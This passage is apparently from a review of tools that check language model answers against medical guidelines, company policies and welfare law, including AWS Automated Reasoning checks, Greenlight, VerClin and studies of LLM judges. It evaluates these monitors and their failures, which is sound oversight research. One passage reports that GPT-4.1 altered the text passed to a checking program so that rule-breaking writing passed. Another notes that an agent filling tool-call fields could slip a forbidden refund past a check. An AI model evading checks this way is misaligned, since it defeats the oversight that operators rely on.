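2. It defines relations between them, such as "have" for a symptom and "offer" for a test.
3. It writes the rules as an answer set program, which treats whatever it cannot derive as false.

The model then reads a description of a patient and extracts the facts that the rules need. A solver works out which recommendations apply.

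Recommendation 1.2.5 shows the whole process. It tells doctors to consider an urgent CT scan, or an urgent ultrasound scan if CT is not available, for people aged 60 and over who have lost weight and have any of seven other symptoms. In simplified notation, the generated rule for CT is:

consider(urgent CT) :- age ≥ 60, weight loss, 1 {diarrhoea; back pain; …} 7.

The numbers around the braces mean "at least one and at most seven of these". Suppose Hugo is 67, has lost weight and has back pain. These facts satisfy every condition, so the program recommends considering an urgent CT scan.

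In the study, the rule fired for all four patients it applied to, but each time a second rule for the same recommendation also fired when it should not have. This was probably the ultrasound rule. The version in the researchers' prompt has the condition "not available(CT scan)", which is true unless someone has recorded that CT *is* available. That rule would also suggest ultrasound for Hugo, just because his doctor didn't record that the hospital has a scanner.

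Recommendation 1.2.5 is a weak test of how well the model translates, because it was one of six worked examples in the prompt, all from the pancreatic guidance. The example contained a mistake, "X > 60", which would exclude 60-year-olds, but the model corrected it in its rule.

The lung guidance is a fairer test. Three clinicians compared the rules with the original text, and accuracy averaged 54.8 percent. A simpler method that wrote the rules in one step left more recommendations untranslated, and its accuracy of 58.2 percent was not significantly different.

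Most of the errors were omissions, such as dropping the word "urgent". The model also made errors in the order of events. One recommendation is to offer a scan *before* draining the bile duct, but the model never represented the draining as a separate step. Invented content was rare, and the only case in the pancreatic rules was a specialized pancreatic scan in place of an ordinary CT. Some statements produced no rule, such as one that every regional cancer alliance should have rapid access to a certain type of scan. *MedGuideX* (2026), which turns guidelines into Python functions, deliberately discards any recommendation that doesn't fit the form "if this condition, then this action".

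Oncologists also wrote descriptions of 20 pancreatic patients. The program produced 66 recommendations for them, of which 59 were correct (a precision of 89 percent), and it should have produced 77 correct ones (a recall of 77 percent). The combined F1 score was 82.5 percent. But 20 of the 59 correct results came from a single ban on using endoscopic ultrasound to look for cancer in people with hereditary pancreatitis, which counted as correct for every patient. Without it, the score would be about 76 percent. The program also failed to recommend offering further tests in all seven cases where the diagnosis was still unclear after a scan. This is a serious gap in a system for diagnosing cancer, and the combined score doesn't show it. The patient descriptions triggered only about 64 percent of the rules, so the rest remain untested.

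Gupta and colleagues attribute most of these errors to the extracted facts rather than the rules. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the facts matter, using fixed rules that assign lung cancer patients to one of nine treatment scenarios. When a small language model entered the facts in fixed fields and a program calculated the cancer's stage, the rules assigned the same scenario as the patient's clinicians in 67.0 percent of cases. When the rules used a free-text summary and the model's own estimate of the stage, agreement fell to 24.7 percent.

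Even when both had the same facts and the correct stage, the rules agreed with the clinicians in 79.9 percent of cases, compared with 59.5 percent for the model with its best prompt. Asking the model to reason step by step did not help. All the models in the study had about 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the gap may be smaller for larger models.

### Exclusions and unknown facts

A program can also use guidelines to flag dangers that a chatbot might play down. *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical 52-year-old man with chest tightness on exertion and fairly reassuring test results who asks whether he can go home. He has also just taken a 13-hour flight and has a sore calf, which could point to a blood clot. A model that considers only the most likely explanation might reassure him.

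Their system, VerClin, stores each piece of guidance with a priority from "critical" to "low", a set of strong, moderate and weak triggers, and a set of hard exclusions. Each condition can be true, false, unknown, or subject to conflicting evidence. When a trigger is true, the outcome depends on the exclusion:

| Exclusion | Outcome |
|---|---|
| True | The guidance does not apply |
| False | The guidance matches |
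| Unknown | The guidance matches |
| Conflicting evidence | Unresolved |

Letting guidance through when it is unknown whether an exclusion applies makes sense for advice to seek urgent care, because a gap in the record shouldn't suppress a warning. It is riskier for medicines, because a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy could pass this stage if nobody has asked whether the patient is pregnant. An auditor should require an answer before approving the drug.

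If an unknown condition could change the outcome, a language model judges it from the evidence in the conversation, and the rules run again. Other language models, each assigned a specialty such as cardiology, then review the guidance that matched. VerClin keeps any guidance that at least one of them accepts, so this step removes only about a tenth of the matches. The remaining guidance goes to GPT-5.2, which writes the answer, in this order:

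position = 1 + priority (0 for critical, up to 3 for low) + trigger (0 for strong, up to 2 for weak)

Critical guidance with a weak trigger gets a 3, ahead of low-priority guidance with a strong trigger, which gets a 4. In the example, this helps keep the possible clot from being overlooked because of the reassuring tests.

Fan and colleagues tested VerClin on two sets of health conversations from HealthBench, which scores answers against written criteria, and on the reasoning and safety questions of LLMEval-Med, which counts usable answers.

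| | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 37.6 | 41.2 | 79.6 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, high reasoning | 40.4 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
| GPT-5.2 with five retrieved guidelines | 45.7 | 69.9 | 90.5 |
| VerClin | 50.4 | 74.4 | 90.5 |

VerClin beats the unaided model by a wide margin, but most of the gain comes from access to the guidance. Retrieving five relevant passages achieves more than half of the gain on HealthBench Hard and all of it on LLMEval-Med. The guidance came from the benchmarks' own material, including grading criteria, and the researchers corrected VerClin's rules using its failures on the same benchmarks. They acknowledge that the scores therefore do not show how VerClin would perform on new material.

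It is also unclear how much the logic contributes. On HealthBench Professional, removing the language model's judgments about unknown conditions lowered the score by 8.7 points, while removing one part of the formal matching raised it by 0.5. VerClin applies its constraints to GPT-5.2's input and does not check whether the final answer follows the guidance, so an auditor would still have to check the advice that reaches the patient.

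### Exact checks and similarity checks

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a system that checks finished text. The system helps a German expert witness write reports on damaged medical devices for insurers, courts and public authorities. It uses exact logic for questions a computer can decide and a similarity measure for the rest.

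Before the language model writes a description of the damage, logical rules check that it has enough information. Either of two combinations is enough:

(device type and serial number and category) or (category and damage description and party involved)

The system then compares the draft with the source material. Dates, identifiers and other numbers must match exactly, except for their format. For example, it accepts "03.11.2024" for "2024-11-03", but not a different day. For whole statements, it combines five measures of similarity and flags any statement that isn't close enough to something in the source. The researchers planted errors in reports and ran 100 tests of each component. The table shows recall, the share of planted errors the system found.

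| What the system checks | Invented content found | Missing content found |
|---|---|---|
| Required information | not tested | 100% |
| Dates, identifiers and numbers | 83% | 90% |
| Phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Whole statements | 72% | 65% |

The check on required information took less than 20 milliseconds, while the check on statements took an average of 16.6 seconds per chapter. Even the exact comparison missed 17 percent of invented values, presumably because the program has to recognize something as a date or serial number before it can compare it. Statements are harder to check because an invented one can closely resemble a true one, as "the casing was cracked" resembles "the casing was not cracked."

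The same division would suit medical advice. A program can check a dose or a CA125 level exactly, but it can only estimate whether an answer explained the risks of an operation.

### Agreement with a guideline and benefit to the patient

These results all measure agreement with a written reference, such as a guideline, a clinician's plan or a list of grading criteria. None of the studies followed patients to see whether their health improved. Lu and colleagues say that agreement on a benchmark does not establish clinical reliability, and Gupta and colleagues say their system is not ready for direct use in clinics.

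The committees that write guidelines weigh studies of benefits and harms, which provides indirect evidence that following a guideline helps. The strength of that evidence varies, and NICE allows a committee to make recommendations by consensus when good studies are lacking.

A recommendation can also be wrong. In January 2026, NICE removed an incorrect recommendation on blood tests for myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, according to the cancer guideline's *Update information*. Until then, a model that repeated the mistake would have scored higher on compliance than one that avoided it.

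Even a correct recommendation may not suit a particular patient. A frail man of 85 might reasonably decline a scan if he would refuse any treatment that followed. Advice that accepts his decision could be best for him and still count as a departure from the guideline.

To show that a checker benefits patients, researchers would have to randomly assign clinics to use it or not, then compare outcomes such as survival and complications from unnecessary tests. A rise in adherence would show only that doctors followed the guideline more often.

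### The cost of false alarms

Cancer guidelines deliberately accept many false alarms. In May 2025, NICE changed its advice on stomach and oesophageal cancer to recommend a cancer referral for people whose symptoms indicate at least a 3 percent probability of the disease. At a probability of 3 percent, about 97 of every 100 people referred do not have it. A checker that wrongly requires further referrals adds to a burden that NICE has already weighed against the benefits.

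False alarms can also outnumber correct warnings when errors are rare. Sigloch and Benzmüller do not report how often their system flags correct statements. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 statements are invented and that the system finds 72 percent of them, or 36. If it also flags 10 percent of the 950 correct statements, it raises 95 false alarms, so nearly three in four warnings would be wrong. A doctor who sees false alarms every day may start to dismiss correct warnings too.

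Checking warnings also takes time. The expert witness wrote three reports with the system and three without it. Total working time was 30 percent lower with the system, but the final review took twice as long. It is impossible to tell how much of the extra review time went on false alarms, because there were only six reports and the false alarms were not counted.

If an audit counts only missed warnings, a chatbot can score well by sending everyone with chest pain to hospital, just as the hospital alarm model could satisfy its safety rules by calling a doctor for every patient. The auditor should therefore report unnecessary warnings as well as missed ones. The system's response should also depend on the rule. Blocking a drug is reasonable when the record confirms a contraindication, but a note for later review is enough when the advice only omits an option that the guideline says to "consider".

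## Checking a language model's answers against a written policy

When a company's chatbot tells a customer that a refund is due, the company needs to know whether its policy supports that answer. It can translate the policy and the answer into logic and have a solver compare them, or it can show both to a second language model and ask for a verdict. The second method is cheaper and usually approves more correct answers, but the verdict may depend very little on the policy.

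### How Amazon's checker works

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells its policy checker under the name Automated Reasoning checks. Bayless and colleagues describe how it works. Before the chatbot goes into service, a language model turns the policy into a "policy model", a set of variables with plain English descriptions and rules that connect them. Here are two rules from their example, the admission policy of a park:

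isLowSeason → admissionFee = 0.75 × baseFee

2 × customerCredits ≤ admissionFeeAfterDiscount

The second rule lets visitors pay at most half the fee in credits. People can then correct the policy model. The software warns them about unused variables and contradictory rules, and the solver generates test cases. The software also displays the rules in English, using fixed templates so that no language model can introduce an error at this step.

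Once the chatbot is running, a language model translates each question and answer into premises and a conclusion, using the policy model's variables. For example, "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" becomes the premise "fund ≥ 50" and the conclusion "entry allowed".

Three language models do this translation separately. The confidence score of a claim is the share of them whose translation supports it:

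confidence = translations that imply "premise → conclusion" / all translations

A solver compares the translations, so formulas that look different but mean the same thing count as agreeing. A translation that rules out the premise doesn't count as support, because it would imply the claim trivially. If two models translate an answer as "entry not allowed" and the third as "entry allowed", the claims score 2/3 and 1/3. By default, the system requires 3/3 and reports anything lower as ambiguous.

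Agreement among the three models protects against misreading the answer, but not against misreading the policy. All three use the same policy model, so if it contains a wrong rule, they can agree on what the answer means and the solver will still check it against that rule.

Suppose a policy grants parental leave to employees who have at least one year of service and have submitted a form. The system can return seven verdicts:

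| Verdict | Meaning | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The conclusion must be true | "You have two years' service and sent the form, so you qualify" |
| Invalid | The conclusion must be false | "You have three months' service, so you qualify" |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion could be true or false | "You have two years' service, so you qualify" |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the policy model | "You have minus two years' service, so you qualify" |
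| Translation ambiguous | The three translations disagree | "They can take leave", with no hint of who "they" are |
| No translations | The policy model has no variables for the text | "It will rain today" |
| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long | An answer with hundreds of linked claims |

Only "valid" counts as approval in the researchers' tests. This is the right standard for an entitlement.

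### A visitor with $35.40

The park normally charges $50, and 75 percent of that in the low season. Visitors over 65 get a 40 percent discount, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee. Credits are worth $1 each toward admission, and visitors can buy them in packs of five for $3. Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25 percent. A 10 percent tax applies to the "final expense".

A senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers that $35.40 is not enough.

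| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Cash toward the fee | $32.50 | $23.125 |
| Cost of the credits | none | $9.00 |
| Total before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
| Total with tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

The visitor is 35 cents short without credits, but can get in with 6 cents to spare by applying 15 credits. When Bayless and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 to judge the chatbot's answer, both approved it. Both models dismissed credits because they reduce the discount, but neither calculated the total.

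The solver returned "satisfiable", with one scenario in which the visitor buys 15 credits and gets in and another in which they buy none and don't get in, so the system withheld approval. Strictly, though, the chatbot's answer is wrong, because the visitor asked whether they *can* get in, and buying enough credits would let them. The system treats the number of credits as a missing fact, when it is the visitor's choice. Its logic has no quantifiers, so it cannot express "some number of credits would be enough".

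The result also depends on what "final expense" means. The policy model applies the tax to what the visitor spends, $32.125. If the tax applied to the full fee of $38.125, the total would be $35.94 and the chatbot's answer would be correct. The park has to decide which reading applies, because the solver cannot determine this.

### What 99 percent soundness means

The researchers' main test used 522 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents, with 349 correct answers and 173 incorrect ones. The researchers made most of the incorrect answers by altering correct ones, for example by removing a necessary condition. Nobody vetted the policy models. The reported counts add up to 1,566, so the system apparently checked each pair three times.

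The headline result is a soundness of 99.2 percent. Bayless and colleagues calculate soundness as:

soundness = 1 − false approvals / all cases

The system approved 176 of 1,566 answers, and 13 of those it approved were wrong, so 99.2 percent of all answers were not wrongly approved (1 − 13/1,566). It approved 2.5 percent of the wrong answers (the false positive rate) and 15.6 percent of the correct ones (the recall).

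By this definition, a checker that rejects everything has a soundness of 100 percent, and one that approves everything would score 67 percent on this test, because only a third of the answers are wrong. The paper also describes soundness in words, as the probability that "content classified as valid is actually valid", but that is a different measure, usually called precision, and it was 92.6 percent. An employee who sees "valid" on the screen needs to know the precision, because it shows how often approvals are wrong, which was 7.4 percent of the time in this test.

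| Checker | Soundness | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, three translations agree | 99.2% | 2.5% | 15.6% | 7.4% |
| Solver, two of three agree | 98.7% | 4.0% | 20.3% | 9.0% |
| Solver, one translation | 98.6% | 4.2% | 31.7% | 6.2% |
| Three language model judges agree | 98.3% | 5.0% | 29.0% | 7.9% |
| One language model judge | 94.8% | 15.6% | 53.5% | 12.6% |
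| RefChecker, a fact-checking tool | 84.4% | 47.2% | 87.6% | 21.1% |

Requiring three translations to agree reduced false approvals from 22 to 13, but it also reduced correct approvals from 332 to 163. The answers that passed were no more reliable than before. Randomly discarding half of the approvals from a single translation would have left about 11 false approvals and a soundness of 99.3 percent. Randomly discarding nearly half of the three judges' approvals would have raised their soundness to about 99.1 percent. Much of the advantage on this measure therefore comes from approving fewer answers.

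The solver has some advantage beyond strictness. With one translation, it approved slightly more correct answers than the three judges and slightly fewer wrong ones. The judges used Claude Sonnet 3.7, now an old model. Newer models should be better judges, but also better translators.

The share of approvals that are wrong also depends on how often the chatbot makes mistakes. At the false positive rate and recall measured in this test, about 1.8 percent of approvals would be wrong if the chatbot answered 90 percent of questions correctly, and about 14 percent if it answered half correctly. An auditor should therefore ask for both measures and estimate the chatbot's own error rate separately.

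### What human vetting adds

The policies in the main test were short and self-contained. Bayless and colleagues also studied a more realistic one, the refund policy of the airline Ryanair. The first translation had made its rules on denied boarding contradictory. The 62 test items came from the policy's text, a language model and three people.

| Policy model | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
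|---|---|---|
| Without vetting | 11 of 44 | 2 of 18 |
| With vetting | 20 of 44 | 0 of 18 |

Vetting nearly doubled the number of correct approvals and removed both false approvals. However, only about a third of the items were new to the people who revised the policy model, so some of the others may have guided their changes. The test also included only 18 wrong answers, and a checker that approves 15 percent of wrong answers would have about a 5 percent chance of approving none of them. Even after vetting, the system rejected more than half of the correct answers.

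Under the airline's rule on delays, passengers may be entitled to a refund if their flight departs at least five hours late. The airline would also have to clarify whether this includes passengers who waited and took the flight.

Long documents would take much more than the several person-hours this policy needed. When the researchers ran the system on a 274-page document, it produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules. Spending one minute on each rule would take about 24 hours, and a minute may not be enough to notice a missing exception.

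### The product in 2026

The service became generally available in August 2025. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", but in the paper's main test the system detected 15.6 percent of correct responses and had an overall accuracy of 42.7 percent. AWS repeated the "up to 99%" figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). A more detailed AWS post, *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, limits the claim to "unambiguous translations", which excludes answers on which the translations disagree. Customers would still have to handle those answers some other way.

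AWS's user guide, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, lists other limits. The checks work only in English and only on complete responses. They return findings but do not block anything, so the customer's own software has to handle bad answers. A "valid" result covers only what the policy's variables capture. In the guide's example, a student claims, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy model has a variable for a doctor's note but none for whether it is genuine, the checks can find this claim valid.

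In June 2026, AWS added software that helps repair policy models. *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announces two modes, the first of which corrects rules. In AWS's example, an assistant answers that a part-time employee with eight months of service qualifies for parental leave. The expected result in the customer's test is "invalid", but the checker returns "valid" because its only rule grants leave after six months and doesn't exclude part-time staff. The software proposes a change, reruns the customer's tests, and adjusts the change if they still fail.

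The second mode clarifies variables. For instance, a policy model might contain both "tenureMonths" and "monthsOfService", so the three translators disagree about which to use. The software can merge the two variables. It can also add a note on whether to enter 5 percent as 5 or 0.05. In both modes, a person must approve each change before it takes effect.

A repair can pass every test and still be wrong. A rule that excluded part-time employees with less than a year of service would make the failing test above pass but still give the wrong answer for a part-time employee with 13 months of service. If the customer's expected answer is wrong, the software may change a correct rule to match it. AWS recommends comparing the repaired policy model with the source document, using a report that links each rule to the statements it is based on and scores the model's coverage and accuracy.

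The company is also applying automated reasoning to actions. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a service, now in preview, that checks every tool call an AI agent makes, such as a request to issue a refund. Unlike the chatbot checks, Greenlight blocks calls that violate the policy, and it runs outside the agent's software so that the agent cannot bypass it. A language model drafts the rules, and automated reasoning flags conflicts between them. Before approving a new rule, staff can see which past calls it would have blocked. LoanLogics, a mortgage audit company, plans to use Greenlight to check that its agents follow the thousands of policies that lenders receive from agencies, investors and banks.

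A tool call has named fields, so it should need less translation than a chatbot's answer. But the agent fills in those fields, so if it enters "denied boarding" for a passenger who overslept, a refund that the policy forbids could still pass the check.

### When a language model is the judge

A language model judge does not need the rule to be formalized. It reads the rule and the case and answers "compliant" or "non-compliant". Even if its answers are accurate, it may be recognizing a familiar kind of misconduct rather than using the rule.

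In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested five models by changing the rule while keeping the case the same. They deleted the rule, swapped it for one from a different field, or negated it by changing "must" to "must not". They used 3,946 cases from 20 fields, including EU data protection, US health privacy, money laundering and Reddit's content policy. Four of the models were general-purpose. The fifth, Llama Guard 3, is a guard model, trained to classify text as safe or unsafe.

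| Model | Verdicts changed: rule deleted | Rule swapped | Rule negated | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% | 91.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% | 90.9% | 87.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 90.3% | 91.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 51.1% | 50.0% |

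Two of the general-purpose models were slightly more accurate without the rule. Negating the rule changed at most 13.5 percent of a model's verdicts, even though a company that encrypts its data complies with a rule requiring encryption and breaks a rule forbidding it. This may be partly because the prompt included only the first 300 characters of each rule, which could cut off the part that mattered.

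Many of the cases were also easy enough to judge without the rule. Most people could guess that a hospital broke a privacy law by posting patient records online, so a judge that gives the same verdict without the rule is not necessarily making a mistake. Sadhu and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases that a model got right with the rule and wrong without it. Each general-purpose model had only 94 to 187 of these, or 2 to 5 percent of the total. Among these cases, swapping the rule changed 73 to 78 percent of verdicts.

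The researchers conclude that models follow the rule closely when it matters, but their evidence is weak. They selected the cases because removing the rule changed the verdict, so it is unsurprising that replacing it with an irrelevant rule often changed the verdict too. The rate was clearly higher than chance would predict for only one of the four models. Negating the rule changed just 33 to 52 percent of verdicts in these cases.

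How often changing the rule changes a model's verdict also depends on the task. On a dataset of contract clauses, changing the rule altered 32 percent of the verdicts from Llama 3.3 70B, about four times as many as in the main test. Asking models to quote the relevant clause before answering did not significantly improve any model's accuracy, and it made Qwen2.5 worse on the cases where the rule had seemed to affect verdicts least.

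Llama Guard 3 normally looks for 14 fixed categories of unsafe content, but the researchers replaced those with the regulatory rule. It then classified 98.5 percent of cases as compliant, so it would approve nearly every violation. The model was unsuited to this task, but the result doesn't show that every guard model would fail at it.

### Cases that the rule decides

Testing whether a judge uses the rule requires cases that can't be solved without it. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026), an audit published by the same group in August, shows that such cases are rare in existing benchmarks. It uses AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random compliant case above a random violation (0.5 is chance). On the dataset behind the results above, a simple model that only weighs the words in the text scored 0.90 with the rule and 0.93 without it. Four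 of the seven public compliance benchmarks in the audit were similarly easy to solve without the rule.

The audit also tested activation probes, which estimate compliance from a language model's internal activity instead of its answer. The researchers' own probe scored 0.952 with the correct rule, 0.955 with no rule and 0.955 with a rule from another field. Its score fell to 0.563 when it was given the rule without the case. The probe evidently detected something about the case that usually goes with a violation.

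Sadhu and colleagues then built 200 sets of four cases, each combining two rules with two scenarios. Here is an invented set of the same kind:

| | Company deletes data after 30 days | Company deletes data after 400 days |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: delete data within 90 days | compliant | violation |
| Rule: keep data for at least 90 days | violation | compliant |

Each rule and each scenario appears once with each outcome, so neither is any help without the other. A detector that ignores the rule will give the same verdict for both cases in a column. It will always get two of the four right and never all four. That is why several detectors did worse than random guessing at getting whole sets right:

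| Detector | Sets with all four cases correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 6.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0 to 0.5% |
| Latent Policy Guard, given the rule | 1.0% |
| Activation probes | 0 to 3.5% |
| Best probe retrained on these sets | 11.0% |
| Language model judge, one-word answer | 0% |
| Same judge, reasoning step by step | 74.4% |

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard could not have passed this audit because they used their own fixed safety categories and never received the rule. Latent Policy Guard received the rule and still failed. In a separate test, it correctly identified the applicable clause in 91 to 95 percent of cases, but it changed its verdict only 7.1 percent of the time when that clause was replaced with one that permitted the conduct. An auditor should therefore not accept a correct citation as evidence that the model applied the rule.

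The judge did far better when it could reason before answering, but it still failed on about a quarter of the sets, even though they required only a comparison of two numbers. The sample had only 40 sets, so the judge's true success rate with reasoning could plausibly be anywhere from 59 to 85 percent. The judge had only 8 billion parameters, and larger reasoning models would probably do better.

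### Choosing between a solver and a judge

To compare the two approaches in practice, suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers a day, of which 900 are correct. If the error rates from Amazon's main test applied, the checkers would divide the answers like this:

| Checker | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Left for people to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, three translations | 140 | 3 | 857 |
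| Solver, one translation | 285 | 4 | 710 |
| Three judges, all agree | 261 | 5 | 734 |
| One judge | 481 | 16 | 503 |

The strictest solver lets through 13 fewer wrong answers than a single judge, but people have to review 354 more answers. Whether the extra review is worthwhile depends on how serious a mistake would be. It might be worthwhile for mortgage decisions, but probably not for questions about baggage sizes.

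The solver also takes more computation and upkeep. Redundant translation requires three model calls and takes 5 to 15 seconds per answer on average. The company has to vet the policy model and update it whenever the policy changes, whereas a judge needs only the new text. A probe takes even less computation than a judge, but it requires access to the chatbot's internals.

The solver's clearest advantage is that its verdict must follow from the encoded rules. If someone deletes the rule that grants parental leave after a year, "you qualify" no longer follows. The translation can still introduce assumptions, but the solver does not use a general notion of misconduct to reach its verdict. It also identifies the rules it used, so a third party can rerun the proof.

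A language model judge that gives little weight to the written rule is most dangerous after the rule is amended. If a company cuts the service requirement for leave from 12 months to six, the judge might still reject employees with eight months of service because most such policies require a year. Testing the judge on the old policy would not reveal this error. Before relying on a judge, an auditor should give it cases that the old and new rules decide differently and confirm that its verdicts change. This test takes far less work than formalizing the policy.

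Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) combine the approaches in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*. They use a language model to break an instruction into separate constraints. The model writes a short program for each constraint that a computer can decide, such as a word limit, and judges the others itself, such as a positive tone. A solver then combines the results.

A test of the combined method used 820 pieces of writing, 429 of which broke their instructions. GPT-4.1, used as an ordinary judge, approved 347 of the 429. The combined method approved only 23 of them, while accepting 95 percent of the pieces that followed their instructions. These results probably do not carry over to law, where constraints are much harder to separate and to decide than a word count. The method also needs a capable model, since it did worse than the ordinary judge when run with the smaller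 GPT-4o-mini.

All 23 false approvals happened because GPT-4.1 altered the text it had to send to the checking program instead of copying it exactly. The altered version followed the instructions, so it passed the check. Using ordinary code to copy the text would presumably prevent this.

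## Checking legal decisions and the reasons given for them

When an agency withdraws a benefit, its letter may be the only account of the decision that the person ever sees. If the reason in the letter is wrong, the person may appeal on the wrong point or abandon a good case. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built a system that checks such reasons against the law, and tested it on CalFresh, California's version of the federal food-assistance program. The system checks the letter rather than whatever produced it, so it doesn't matter whether a model, a fixed set of rules or a caseworker made the decision. It works in four steps:

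1. A program splits California's eligibility manual into provisions and collects their key terms, such as "gross income", into one vocabulary.
2. A language model, OpenAI's o1, turns each provision into an "if, then" rule, which the system stores with its section number.
3. The same model translates the reason in the letter. The facts come from the published record of the person's appeal hearing.
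4. An SMT solver checks whether the rules, the facts, the reason and the decision can all be true together.

If the constraints can't all be satisfied together, the unsatisfiable core points to the sections involved. This result means the reason given doesn't justify the decision, though the decision may still be correct.

In the paper's worked example, a man in San Diego lived alone, worked 14 hours a week at Target and received unemployment benefits. The county ended his food benefits because his gross income exceeded the limit for a household of one.

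| | Per month |
|---|---|
| Wages | $728.11 |
| Unemployment benefit | $1,950.30 |
| Gross income | $2,678.41 |
| Limit used in the study | $2,082.00 |

The encoded rule is:

gross income > limit → not eligible

The solver returned "sat" for the termination. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" and kept everything else the same, it returned "unsat", and the unsat core pointed to section 63-409.111, the source of the income rule.

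The hearing decision contains two points that this check skips. The first is that the ordinary limit is $1,354, while $2,082 is a higher limit for households with a special status. The man's income was over both, but for someone with $1,700 the choice of limit could decide the case. The second is that the man accepted the county's figures and objected only that, as he had understood it, unemployment benefit would not count as income. Without it, he would have been far below either limit. The regulations do count it, but the system treated his total income as a fact and so never tested his objection.

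### Fifty cases and their opposites

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla used 50 hearing cases, ten in each of five areas of eligibility. They counted every original explanation as coherent with its decision, then made 50 incoherent cases by reversing the decisions. The last column of the table shows the F1 score for how well the system located the right provision in the reversed cases.

| Area | Originals classified correctly | Reversed cases classified correctly | Locating the provision (F1) |
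|---|---|---|---|
| Student status | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.64 |
| Income | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.51 |
| Residency | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.79 |
| Citizenship | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.83 |
| Resources | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.72 |

The paper reports an overall accuracy of 0.977, although these figures average 0.98. It attributes the low F1 score for income to the greater nuance of that area of law, but this explanation is odd because the rule compares two numbers. Inconsistent labelling might also contribute. For the gross income rule, the worked case cites section 63-409.111, but an excerpt from the rule set cites section 63-301.1.

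The accuracy figure is weak evidence of how well the method works on real letters, because the reversed cases contain errors that hardly any county would make, such as approving someone because their income is too high. A program given only a list of which reasons are grounds for refusal would catch nearly all of these cases. Real mistakes are more like using the wrong limit or counting a job that has ended. The hearing records show how each appeal turned out, so letters that judges rejected would have made a much better test.

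A "sat" result is also too weak to justify a refusal. Suppose the man's income had been $1,000. The income rule would then not restrict the outcome, so terminating his benefits would be consistent with it. Checking the encoded reason wouldn't reveal the error, because in the worked case it has the same "if, then" form as the rule and stays true when the income is low. To catch the baseless termination, the system would also have to encode the letter's claim that his income was over the limit.

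The reversed cases suggest a better solution, which is to run the same test that proved the lender must refuse Ben. "Eligible" returns "unsat" at $2,678.41, but it would not at $1,000. The study used this test only to create bad examples, but a county could run it on every refusal before sending the letter. Approvals would need more work, because the income and residency rules printed in the paper can prove only that someone is ineligible.

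One printed rule has a different error. The manual requires students to meet an exemption to be eligible, but the encoding, "student → exemption", leaves out eligibility, so it means that every student has an exemption. A student without one contradicts the rule whatever the county decides, so the check would return "unsat" even for a correct refusal. This may explain some of the errors on student status, the only area that had any.

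### Working back from a penalty

The study by Hsia and colleagues, which supplied the earlier example of an insurer's improvement plan, uses 87 penalty cases that Taiwan's Financial Supervisory Commission had already decided. For each one, a language model identifies the provisions the case cites, a search adds related provisions from a database of 75 laws, and the model writes the constraints. The average case has 13 variables and 31 constraints.

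After confirming that the encoded law is consistent, the solver checks whether the law, the facts and the statement "no penalty" are unsatisfiable together. They should be, because the regulator did impose a penalty. If this check returns "sat", the model rewrites the constraints until the check returns "unsat". The solver then looks for the smallest change to the facts that would have avoided the penalty.

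The model's first attempt was correct in 86.2 percent of cases, according to a manual review. Its errors included leaving out affected clients and failing to set a fine to zero once the company complied.

Rewriting the constraints until the violation appears is a reasonable way to explain a known penalty, but it cannot work when a company's guilt is still in question. It also catches only constraints that forbid too little, since those that forbid too much easily pass the second check. The sample contained no innocent companies, so the study cannot show how often the system would wrongly find a violation.

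Hsia and colleagues also asked a language model to find compliant facts without a solver. Compliance was possible in 63 of the cases, and the researchers made it impossible in the other 24 by adding a contradiction.

| | Model answered "possible" | Model answered "impossible" |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance possible (63) | 13 | 50 |
| Compliance impossible (24) | 8 | 16 |

The model was right in 33 percent of cases, whereas answering "possible" every time would have been right in 72 percent. The paper gives the solver a score of 100 percent, but it used the solver's own answers as the answer key. The comparison shows that this model was bad at keeping track of a dozen linked variables, but not that a company following the solver's advice would have satisfied the regulator.

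### Applicability, compliance and effect

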